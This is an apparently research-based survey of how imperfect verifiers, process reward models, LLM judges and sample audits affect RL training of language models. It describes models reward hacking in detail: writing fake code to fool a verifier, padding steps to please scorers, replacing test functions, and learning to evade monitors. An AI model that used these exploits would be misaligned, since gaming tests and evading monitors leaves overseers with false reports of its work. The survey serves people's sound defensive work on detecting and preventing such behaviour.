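Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, each time a prompt came up, they reversed every result for its whole group of answers with probability p. The average score was 0.890 with accurate results, stayed within 1 percentage point of that with p up to 20%, fell by about 2 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The confidence intervals allow a loss of nearly 3 points at 20%.

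The model can still learn because the errors partly cancel. In GRPO, an answer's score relative to its group is called its advantage, A. Reversing all the test results in a group changes A to −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA, or (1 − 2p)A. At 20% noise, the average signal keeps its direction and 60% of its original strength.

Filtered-sample training can't rely on this cancellation. A wrong answer that passes by chance stays in the data, and later batches don't correct for it. If a verifier misjudged 20% of all answers at random, 20% of the retained samples would be wrong on a prompt that the model solves half the time, and more than 99% would be wrong on a prompt that it solves once in 1,000 attempts. These errors would at least be spread over many different answers, so the model would be unlikely to learn one consistent exploit from them.

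An exploit is a systematic error, because the same trick passes every time. Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled experiments don't cover such persistent blind spots. They came closer to covering them when they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The peak score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests. The run with the smaller judge then got worse on the real tests even as the judge's scores rose. Each judge had only one run.

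Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced systematic errors on purpose. They trained two small models to add and subtract long decimals, using a variant of GRPO. With an accurate verifier, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors and systematic rejection of some correct answers slowed this down but hardly changed the final score. Systematic false positives did lasting damage, and the amount depended on what the verifier wrongly accepted:

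- When it accepted answers that were merely close to the right number, progress stopped at a lower level. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave.
- When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word, still did most of the arithmetic properly, and also levelled off too low.
- When it accepted anything containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, because the models began writing pretend code and inventing its output.

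Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted answers close to the right number and restricted it to accept errors only above or only below that number. The restricted version accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it were less accurate, especially the larger one, probably because the one-sided errors taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A developer who compared the two verifiers by their false-positive rates before training would have picked the worse one.

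Rarity gave some protection when Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with many short phrases in place of "python". Phrases that were initially common and tended to accompany wrong answers caused a collapse, but rarer ones faded during training. Policy-gradient training seldom samples a rare phrase, and meanwhile it reinforces correct answers that don't contain it. Filtered-sample training gives weaker protection, because it keeps training on any rare false positive that enters the data. The phrases were also not very rare, appearing in 5% to 15% of the original model's answers.

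Occasionally using an accurate verifier also helped. Using it on one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two. Developers who filter samples can use fewer resources because their data are fixed before training starts. They can run a resource-intensive test once on each answer that passed a less intensive one.

### Training on leaky and hardened tests

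The errors in those experiments were artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors that an ordinary test suite makes, and set the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. An earlier audit of two public collections of software tasks found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined accepted at least one wrong solution, but it didn't show what happens to a model trained on such tasks.

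Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with the same settings and random seeds. Zhang rewarded one set for passing the original tests (about three per task) and the other for passing the extra tests (about 105 per task) from MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. The main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and each set had five runs of 400 GRPO steps. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets on 292 other tasks.

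Training on the hardened tests made almost no difference to the models' ability. Models trained on them finished 0.20 percentage points ahead of models trained on the leaky tests. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The leaky tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, so a developer watching only the reward would have overestimated the model.

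One possible reason the leak did so little harm is that many of the apparent false positives were not wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 47.57% were truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. With two other small models, the figures were 45% and 63%.

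The wrong programs looked like honest mistakes and didn't become more common over the 400 steps. A search for signs of hacking found none. The models had already produced the same kinds of wrong output before training, so the leaky tests seem to have rewarded existing kinds of errors without introducing new ones. Runs of 800 steps on the two other models showed no growth either, although the data for one were too noisy to rule out a modest rise.

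These results are reassuring for policy-gradient training of small models on short tasks, but less so for filtered-sample training, because the same data contain many prompts like prompt B. In about 12% of the groups where at least one of the eight answers passed, every passing answer was a false positive according to the extra tests. A developer who filtered those samples would have had only these false positives to train on for those prompts, and many of them would have been actually wrong.

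Zhang also showed that developers can find most of the leaks before training by drawing 16 answers per task from the base model and running them on both the original and the extra tests. Of the answers that pass the original tests, the share that fail the extra ones is the task's leakiness. This score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded answers that were false positives during training. On tasks flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of all false positives.

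The audit works poorly where successes are rare, because it can use only answers that pass. Each of the three models had one task that the audit scored as free of leaks but where more than half of the rewarded answers turned out to be false positives. The base models had passed those tasks only one to four times in 16 attempts. Finding no false positives among four passing answers is consistent with a true leakiness of 60%. If a model passes a prompt once in 1,000 attempts, 16 samples will almost always contain no passing answer to check.

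### Errors shared across prompts

Another way to decide which verifier errors to fix first is to count the prompts for which the verifier accepts the same wrong answer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a task small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters learned to multiply single digits, with 64 prompts and 100 possible answers. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. The chosen wrong answer was different for every prompt in some conditions, shared within groups of prompts in others, and the same for all 64 prompts in the last. The false-positive rate was the same in every condition.

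Before reinforcement learning, about 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers belonged to wrong ones, averaged over prompts. When each wrong answer passed on only one prompt, training reduced this to 2.5%. When the same answer passed everywhere, the figure ended at 16.0%, a rise small enough to be chance. At three times the learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points on average and increased in all ten runs, while the wrong answers accepted on one prompt still shrank. (At the highest learning rates, even those grew.)

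This happens because prompts affect one another through the model's shared parameters. The training method compares each answer's reward with the prompt's pass rate, V. A wrong answer therefore has an advantage of 1 − V on a prompt that accepts it, which raises its probability, and −V on a prompt that rejects it, which lowers its probability. Each effect is also proportional to how often the model gives the answer to that prompt. Roughly, an exploit grows if the share of its probability that falls on accepting prompts is larger than the pass rate. An exploit that grew early in training may start to shrink as the model improves and the pass rate rises. When Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the model, the number of prompts sharing an error no longer mattered.

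They then compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on every prompt, one common to all the prompts and one specific to each. One repair removed the common answer, and the other removed all the specific ones. Each removed 64 errors, so the repairs were equal by a simple count. Removing the common answer led to 98.7% accuracy after training, compared with 90.9% for the other repair. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points, with a confidence interval of 22 to 55. The verifier's own scores were above 97% in every case, so the developer would not have noticed the problem from them.

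Both Zhang's experiment and this one used policy-gradient training, where narrowly accepted errors shrink because of negative updates from prompts where they are rejected. Filtered-sample training has no such updates, so narrow exploits may not disappear on their own. The growth of widely accepted exploits is more likely to carry over, because an exploit that works on many prompts has many chances to enter the data, and every copy trains the same parameters.

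Li and colleagues have not tested whether the result holds for large language models. If it does, developers should protect test files before adding more test cases, because tampering with tests works on far more prompts than exploiting any one missing edge case. Testing a clean copy of the project stops the tampering on every prompt, including those the model has never solved.

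## Checking the reasoning as well as the result

Checking the reasoning can remove bad answers that no test of the result would catch. It doesn't weaken an exploit that passes both checks, and it has weaknesses of its own that a model can exploit.

### How a process check works

In a filtered pipeline, it makes sense to test the result first and run the process check only on the answers that passed, because the process check takes more computation. A process-level verifier scores the reasoning in each of these answers, and the developer keeps only those that score high enough. The verifier can be a process reward model, which is a language model trained to score each step given the problem and the steps before it. It can also be a judge, which is a general-purpose model prompted to look for errors, or a model that grades the answer against a rubric listing what a sound solution to that problem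 must contain.

A process reward model scores each step, so the developer has to combine the scores. The table applies three rules for doing this to hypothetical answers in which each sound step scores 0.95 and an invalid step scores 0.2.

| Answer | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, all sound | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 5 steps, one invalid | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 20 steps, all sound | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
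| 20 steps, one invalid | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

The mean is the easiest rule to exploit, because padding the flawed answer with 15 trivial steps raises its score from 0.80 to 0.91. The product scores a sound 20-step answer far below a sound 5-step one. The minimum avoids both problems but relies on a single step's score. If the scorer wrongly marks down 2% of sound steps, the minimum rule rejects about a third of sound 20-step answers.

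The best rule also depends on what the scorer learned to predict. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) use the last step's score for a model that estimates the chance of eventual success, and the lowest step score for a model that looks for the first error.

In software tasks, the steps are the agent's actions. In the running example, the transcript would show the model opening the test file and deleting the comparison, so a judge has a good chance of catching the exploit even though the test result looks perfect. However, nearly all the published evidence on process checks comes from mathematics.

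### Right answers from invalid steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used expert iteration in the first thorough comparison of outcome and process feedback, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. One version generated 96 solutions per problem and learned from those with the correct final number. Another version imitated solutions written by people, which counts as process feedback because a person supplied every step.

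The version trained on filtered samples got 23.5% of final answers wrong, nearly the same as the 22.3% for the version trained on human solutions. But when human annotators read the solutions with correct final answers, they found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the filtered-sample version, compared with 11.4% for the human-solution version. The annotators often disagreed, and the 19.8% figure could be as low as 8% if both had to object to a solution or as high as 32% if one objection was enough.

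That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a process check, because the two versions learned from different solutions. A closer test changed only how samples were selected. Instead of filtering for right answers, the researchers trained on the sample that a reward model scored highest. The same kind of reward model chose the final answer in both cases, and the share of correct final answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

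This reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet it agreed with human labels of individual steps 85% of the time, compared with 77% for its own training labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

On harder problems, bad steps lead to right answers quite often. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had Claude examine the ones with correct final answers. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of those, and a filter that checks only the final answer would keep all of these flawed samples.

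Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such answers into six types. Four annotators examined solutions to competition problems from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
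| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing three cases and declaring a rule for all numbers | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing down the correct answer after a derivation that led nowhere | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

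Miracle steps are more worrying as training data than a sign error that doesn't affect the answer. They are closer to an exploit because the model can use them on any problem whose answer it can recall. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other types of false positive. They take this as a sign that the model had memorised many of the answers, though they note that the evidence is only a correlation.

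Larger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 problems where all of the small model's correct answers had relied on flawed reasoning, GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Both models are now outdated, and the problems were chosen to make this mistake likely.

### Rewarding the reasoning with a rubric

To discourage these flaws, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem, then trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 using the rubric. This model detected false positives with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a Qwen3 model of the same size prompted with a description of the six types, and 0.38 for an existing process reward model.

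Even so, 17.6% of the answers that scored a full 10 were false positives. A developer who filtered with this model and kept only perfect scores would still train on a fair number of flawed solutions.

Mang and colleagues used the rubric score as the reward in PPO instead of a check on the final answer. Their main measure was the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 samples had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding school competition, the model trained on final answers reached 26.7% and the one trained on rubric scores 62.6%. Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118, probably because the rubric-trained model wrote out more steps and so had more chances to make mistakes.

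These are large improvements, but Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that the rubric model learned from, and judged the final solutions. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. They didn't test whether Gemini could have scored the solutions just as well without rubrics. Their experiment also provides little evidence about a two-check filter, because the rubric replaced the outcome check and the training used a policy gradient.

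### Keeping answers whose reasoning and result agree

Ye and colleagues come closer to filtered-sample training with a method called PROF (process consistency filter), which uses step scores only to choose among samples:

1. The model answers a problem several times, and a program checks the final answers.
2. A process reward model scores every step. PROF takes the mean and subtracts a penalty if the answer has only one step or too many, which limits padding.
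3. PROF ranks the correct answers by this score and keeps the best. From the incorrect answers, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest scores.
4. It sets the numbers so that the kept samples are as close as possible to half correct and half incorrect, and GRPO trains on them.

The filter is useful but not very precise. On the samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, discarding the worse-scoring half of the correct answers removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if the half had been chosen at random. By these figures, filtering lowers the flawed share of the correct answers from 26% to about 18%, but also discards about 44% of the sound ones.

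PROF still improved accuracy. The next table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. "Blend" is the common alternative of adding the step scores to the reward.

| Starting model | GRPO | Blend | PROF, random incorrect answers | PROF, lowest-scoring incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
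| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blending in the step scores did worse than ignoring them. The blended model wrote longer and longer answers full of repetitive steps, which raised its mean score. Using the same scores to select samples didn't cause this, and using a much weaker process reward model lowered PROF's result by only about a point. Most of PROF's benefit came from filtering the correct answers, which is the part that a filtered pipeline can copy.

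Ye and colleagues also tried the PROF filter with RAFT++, which trains only on accepted answers. RAFT++ alone averaged 35.27% accuracy with four samples per problem and 37.75% with eight. Drawing eight samples and using PROF to keep four gave 39.29%. This is the most direct evidence that a process check helps filtered-sample training, though the comparison covers only accuracy on one base model.

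The effect on the reasoning was smaller. Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct test answers from the trained GRPO model and 6% of those from the trained PROF model. Both rates are far below the 26% in the earlier samples, so ordinary training on final answers may have brought most of the improvement, although the earlier samples came from different problems.

Process checks have raised final accuracy in other experiments too. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the verdicts of a verifier that explained its judgement of each step. The model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching the known answer. When the verifier only labelled the steps, the average was 44.1%, hardly better than checking the answer.

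### Models learn to please step scorers

Step scores become much less reliable once a model trains to maximise them. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on AIME problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With one scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so a scorer that takes the minimum over steps does not penalise it.

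Tiwari and colleagues had the first model's solutions reworded, without changing the mathematics, to see how much of its gain came from style. Before training, the average score on a fresh set of problems was 0.246. Training raised it to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. About 43% of the gain therefore depended on the wording. The rest wasn't real progress either, because almost all the answers were still wrong.

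Similar failures have occurred with other scorers. In *ScalePRM*, models pasted an unrelated, already solved problem after their own answer and got full marks. They also split simple operations into many tiny steps when the reward included the share of correct steps, or put the whole solution into one step when a different formula rewarded that. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes models that ended up giving empty or single-step answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a case in which accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%.

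A filter that also checks the result blocks the simplest of these tricks, because a single empty sentence has no correct final number. Filtering also optimizes less strongly against the scorer. The first round's samples come from a model that has never trained against the scorer, but later samples come from a model trained to imitate answers that scored highly, so the same drift towards high-scoring style could still appear, only more slowly. None of these experiments measured this drift over repeated rounds of filtering.

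### Judges that accept empty text

Judges can fail even when no model has been trained against them. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the reference answer and a response with no content, then asked whether the response was correct. The acceptance rates below are for one set of general questions.

| Judge | A blank space | "Thought process:" | Average of ten empty responses |
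|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.8% | 73.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 28.9% | 10.4% |
| o1 | 0.3% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

These judges are all old, and they compared responses with a reference instead of scoring steps. The better ones were already fairly robust, but an error rate of 0.5% is enough for filtered-sample training to pick up an exploit occasionally. The problem was first noticed in a training run that collapsed into producing such openings.

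Zhao and colleagues mostly fixed this problem by training a judge on 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong. The judge then accepted the ten responses almost none of the time. The fix may not hold against a new search for weaknesses. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges hardened in a similar way still accepted newly found tricks 9% to 31% of the time.

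When judges make mistakes, they also tend to accept wrong answers, which is the kind of error that hurts a filter. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by its three best small judges were of this kind. Judges can miss more wrong answers as the model being judged improves, presumably because its wrong answers become more convincing. In one study in the survey, a verifier without access to reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

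### Two checks in series

Two imperfect checks would make a very good filter if their errors were independent. For example, if a test accepted 1% of wrong answers and a process check accepted 10%, then 1% × 10% of wrong answers, or one in 1,000, would pass both.

If the errors have a correlation ρ across wrong answers, the share that passes both checks is

e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)).

For the same two checks, this gives:

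| Correlation of errors | Wrong answers that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% |

A correlation of only 0.3 makes the process check worthless, because it then accepts every wrong answer that the test accepts.

Correlations between model judges are often higher than that. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three frontier models from different companies on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, the second repeats about 60% of the first one's errors, instead of 8%.

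Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Using a different kind of checker doesn't guarantee independence. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated 96.0% of another type of scoring model's most confident errors, compared with 50.3% expected by chance. Pairing a frontier judge with a small open one worked better in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where the correlation between the two groups was only 0.07.

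A program that runs tests and a model that reads reasoning probably share fewer errors than two judges do, but the developer can accidentally link their errors by showing the judge the right answer. Rahman and colleagues found that a verifier shown the reference answer marked flawed steps as correct when the final result was right. In a filtered pipeline, every answer that reaches the process check has already passed the test, and a judge given this information is likely to be lenient with the flawed answers it should catch. Hiding both the reference answer and the test result from the judge avoids this problem and has no drawback.

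The process check's effect on the training data depends on how it treats answers that already passed the test. If it accepts a share s of the false answers and a share t of the correct ones, it multiplies the ratio of false to correct answers by s/t. For prompts that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts, a test with a 0.1% false-positive rate leaves half of the accepted answers false. If the process check then accepts 10% of the false answers and 50% of the correct ones, the false share falls to 17%. If it accepts 70% of the false answers instead, it makes the data worse by raising the false share to 58%.

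A t of 50% is plausible on hard problems. The same verifier that performed poorly with the stronger model rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A developer should therefore measure s and t on hard prompts among answers that have passed the test.

### The effect on weighting

A process check that only accepts or rejects samples doesn't fix the weighting problem, because fine-tuning still pushes the model towards each exploit that gets through as hard as before. Drawing 64 samples for each of 1,000 prompts like prompt B, where the model never succeeds honestly, yields exploits for about 62 prompts. A check that catches 90% of these exploits leaves about 6 prompts with one, and a check that catches 30% leaves about 44.

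A graded score weights each answer by its apparent quality. Restoring probability weighting would divide the weight of a once-in-1,000 exploit by about 1,000, while multiplying the loss by a quality score of 0.9 reduces it by only a tenth. If the developer also makes the weights for each prompt add up to 1, even that reduction disappears on prompt B, because the exploit is the only accepted answer.

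Ranking can give exploits more weight on prompts like A, where the model solves the task legitimately half the time. If the developer keeps only the best-scoring answer and the exploit is always the most neatly written, its expected weight rises from 0.002 to 0.062, the same increase as when the developer keeps only the shortest answer.

PROF's ranking also gives no protection when correct answers are rare. When it draws 16 samples and keeps 8, its target is 4 correct ones, so on any problem with 4 or fewer correct answers it keeps them all, however poor their reasoning. A minimum score applied to every prompt would close this gap, but it might also remove some rare honest solutions. A scorer trained in advance can undervalue valid reasoning unlike what it was trained on, as Mang and colleagues caution about their own rubric model.

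## Auditing the samples that pass the filter

Verifiers and process checks run on every sample, so they have to be fast. An audit is a slower check of a small part of what they let through. In the pause between filtering and fine-tuning, the developer draws some of the retained samples, and a person or a strong model reads each one in full, including the reasoning and any actions.

The simplest response to an exploit is to delete the sample that contains it. The same trick probably occurs in other retained samples, so the developer should also search them for it, for example by listing every answer that edits a test file. Repairing the verifier is usually better than deleting samples, because the developer can rerun the repaired verifier on answers already sampled and the repair also protects later rounds. If the exploit is widespread and the verifier is hard to repair, the remaining option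 is to stop the round.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a paper on predicting reward hacking, cites Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) for reports that exploits had begun to outpace developers' ability to filter or fix them. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes renewed efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour, and warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

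### How many samples to read

Suppose a share s of the retained samples are exploits and the reader recognises every one. The chance that n randomly chosen samples contain no exploit is (1 − s)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s) ≈ 3/s.

| Share of exploits | Samples to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1.2% | 249 |
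| 0.62% | 482 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A share of 1.2% is worth detecting because about that share of cheating examples has been enough to prime models to cheat much more in later reinforcement learning.

The 0.62% row extends the running example. A developer has 1,000 prompts like B, which the model never solves but exploits once in 1,000 attempts, and 9,940 ordinary prompts, which it solves half the time and cannot exploit. The developer draws 64 answers to each prompt and keeps one accepted answer if there is one. About 62 of the hard prompts yield an exploit, so about 62 of the roughly 10,000 answers in the training data are exploits.

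A random audit of 480 answers will probably reveal the problem, but it finds only three exploits on average and leaves the other 59 in the data, so it is nearly useless for removing them. Even if the audit finds no exploits, the developer can be 95% confident only that their share is below about 0.62%, which still allows for roughly 60 exploits in 10,000 answers.

Readers make mistakes, and one who recognises only half of the exploits needs to read twice as many samples, about 960 in this example. If the same reader wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, they will make about three correct flags and nearly ten false ones, so someone has to check each flag before deleting anything or changing the verifier.

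### Reading the rarest successes first

The developer can find exploits much faster by reading the retained samples in order of pass rate, lowest first. In the example, about 32 of the 64 answers to an ordinary prompt pass, but a hard prompt that yields an exploit usually has only one passing answer. The first sample read is therefore an exploit, and the first 62 samples include all 62 exploits. A random 62 samples would include 0.4 exploits on average.

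Real hard prompts also produce some honest successes. If the model solves each of the 1,000 hard prompts once in 1,000 attempts and finds an exploit equally often, about 120 of the prompts yield an accepted answer, and about half of those answers are exploits.

| | Random order | Lowest pass rate first |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for a 95% chance of finding an exploit | about 500 | 5 |
| Exploits found in 120 readings | 0.7 on average | about 60 |
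| Readings needed to find every exploit | nearly all 10,000 | about 120 |

The audit also keeps the 60 or so honest successes that the developer would lose by dropping low-pass-rate prompts outright. Keeping them seems well worth 120 careful readings. But the pipeline has to record how many answers to each prompt failed, which is easy to forget when only the accepted answers go into the dataset.

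Sorting misses exploits on easy prompts. If the 9,940 ordinary prompts were like prompt A, where the model also exploits the verifier once in 1,000 attempts, they would add about 20 exploits near the end of the list. Missing these is less serious because honest answers to similar prompts would outnumber them by about 500 to one. However, if the developer kept the shortest accepted answer and the exploit was always shortest, these prompts would add about 600 exploits instead of 20.

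Sorting also fails once an exploit becomes common. If the first round of training teaches the model to exploit a hard prompt half the time, that prompt's pass rate in the second round will be similar to an easy prompt's. A developer can reduce this problem by sorting on the base model's pass rate, or by reading answers to prompts whose pass rate has risen sharply. Genuine learning also raises pass rates, so the second method requires reading more answers. Some of the audited samples should be chosen at random to catch exploits that sorting misses.

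All of this uses rarity only to decide what someone reads. Any exploit the reader overlooks pulls on the model as strongly as before.

### Removing flagged samples or penalizing them

Policy-gradient experiments on Qwen3-4B, a small model, provide some useful evidence about how accurate the reader auditing the samples has to be. The researchers gave the model medium and hard programming problems and told it that a function called run_tests would evaluate its code. They didn't tell it that it could replace the real tests by writing its own function with that name.

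Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack this way in 0.09% of answers, almost exactly the rate in the running example. During GRPO training, hacks outnumbered correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, the model exploited the loophole in about 79% of test answers.

The researchers then added monitors to flag hacks and compared two ways of handling flagged answers. Screening removed them from the training update, while a penalty kept them in but subtracted as much reward as a correct solution earned. The researchers ran each combination of monitor and method three times.

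- With a perfect monitor, the final rate of hacking was 0.9% under screening and about zero under penalties.
- With a monitor whose verdicts were right 90% of the time, penalties left an average of 15%, because one of the three runs still learned to hack. Screening was less effective than penalties at reduced accuracy.
- With a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, penalties reduced hacking to 0%, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during those runs. Under screening, one run learned to hack.
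- With Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, accuracy during training was only about 50%. Penalties still gave some protection, but two of the three screening runs learned to hack.

Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening did less damage to the model's programming ability than the penalty did, leaving it 2.3 percentage points higher at equal monitor accuracy. Three runs per combination is few, especially since most runs either avoided hacking or jumped to between 40% and 60%.

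Penalties have an advantage because the attempts that the monitor catches count against those it misses. The run that failed with the 90% monitor shows how this can go wrong. Nearly every answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and passing the tests added 3. A caught hack lost that 3 and kept 0.5, while a hack that got through earned 3.5. The average reward for hacking was therefore

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

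which is more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. Hacking still paid. With a penalty of 4, a caught hack would earn −0.5 and the average would fall to −0.1, although honest answers flagged by mistake would suffer more too.

Filtered-sample training can screen out flagged answers but can't penalize them, because the model never trains on discarded answers. To penalize the exploit, a developer has to add a training method that makes flagged answers less likely. Without one, the relevant results are those for screening, which suggest that a mediocre judge provides little security.

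Two of the screening failures also apply here. One explains how hacking could rise to 0.9% under a perfect monitor. The monitor flagged answers that passed only the model's own tests but allowed answers that replaced the tests and also solved the problem. Those answers preserved the habit of replacing tests. An audit should therefore remove answers that tamper with the tests, even when their code works. Deng and colleagues, who use the same loophole, count such an answer as a hack if the model's replacement tests are harmful, for instance if they would accept a placeholder solution.

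The other failure came from discarding too many answers. In one run, the probe removed more than half of the answers, so the hacks it missed had a large effect on each update. In another, answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was unreliable, and hacks eventually made up nearly all the answers that passed the screen. An audit that deletes many honest answers likewise makes any exploits it misses a larger share of the remaining samples.

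The judge's results are a reason for caution about using a small model as the auditor. Its accuracy at identifying hacks was 67% on held-out examples but fell to about 50% during training. It had trouble with long answers and with code comments that misdescribed the code. In the runs where the model learned to hack, monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end, which suggests that the model was learning to evade them, though there were too few runs to be sure.

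A follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), confirms that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting their systematic flaws. It also reports that when monitors leak more information to the model during training, they suppress hacking better but the model evades them more often. Better-designed monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to 0% in two other settings, medical chat and biography writing.

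A one-round audit gives the model that produced the samples no information about the auditor. But over several rounds, training favours exploits that the auditor overlooks. Changing the auditor between rounds, or keeping a second one for occasional checks, should make a shared blind spot easier to notice.

### When hack-free data still teach hacking

Deleting every exploit might not be enough, as ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as a hack.

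1. They sampled answers with a system prompt (a standing instruction) that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases. With this prompt, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten answers per problem to find honest ones, removed the remaining hacks with a model judge, and checked the data by hand. This left 146 samples.
3. They removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on these honest answers.

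Fine-tuning made the model hack more on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training data, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers. The increase therefore came from removing the prompt.

The reasoning in the retained answers offers an explanation. The model mentioned a test case in half of the samples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered special cases before writing an honest solution. Training without the system prompt taught the model to reason this way unprompted, and that reasoning sometimes led to a hack.

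Among the other models, training on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before training. One commenter on the post suggested that honest final answers affect a model more than hack-related reasoning does if it already hacks often, and less if it rarely hacks. In every model tested, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

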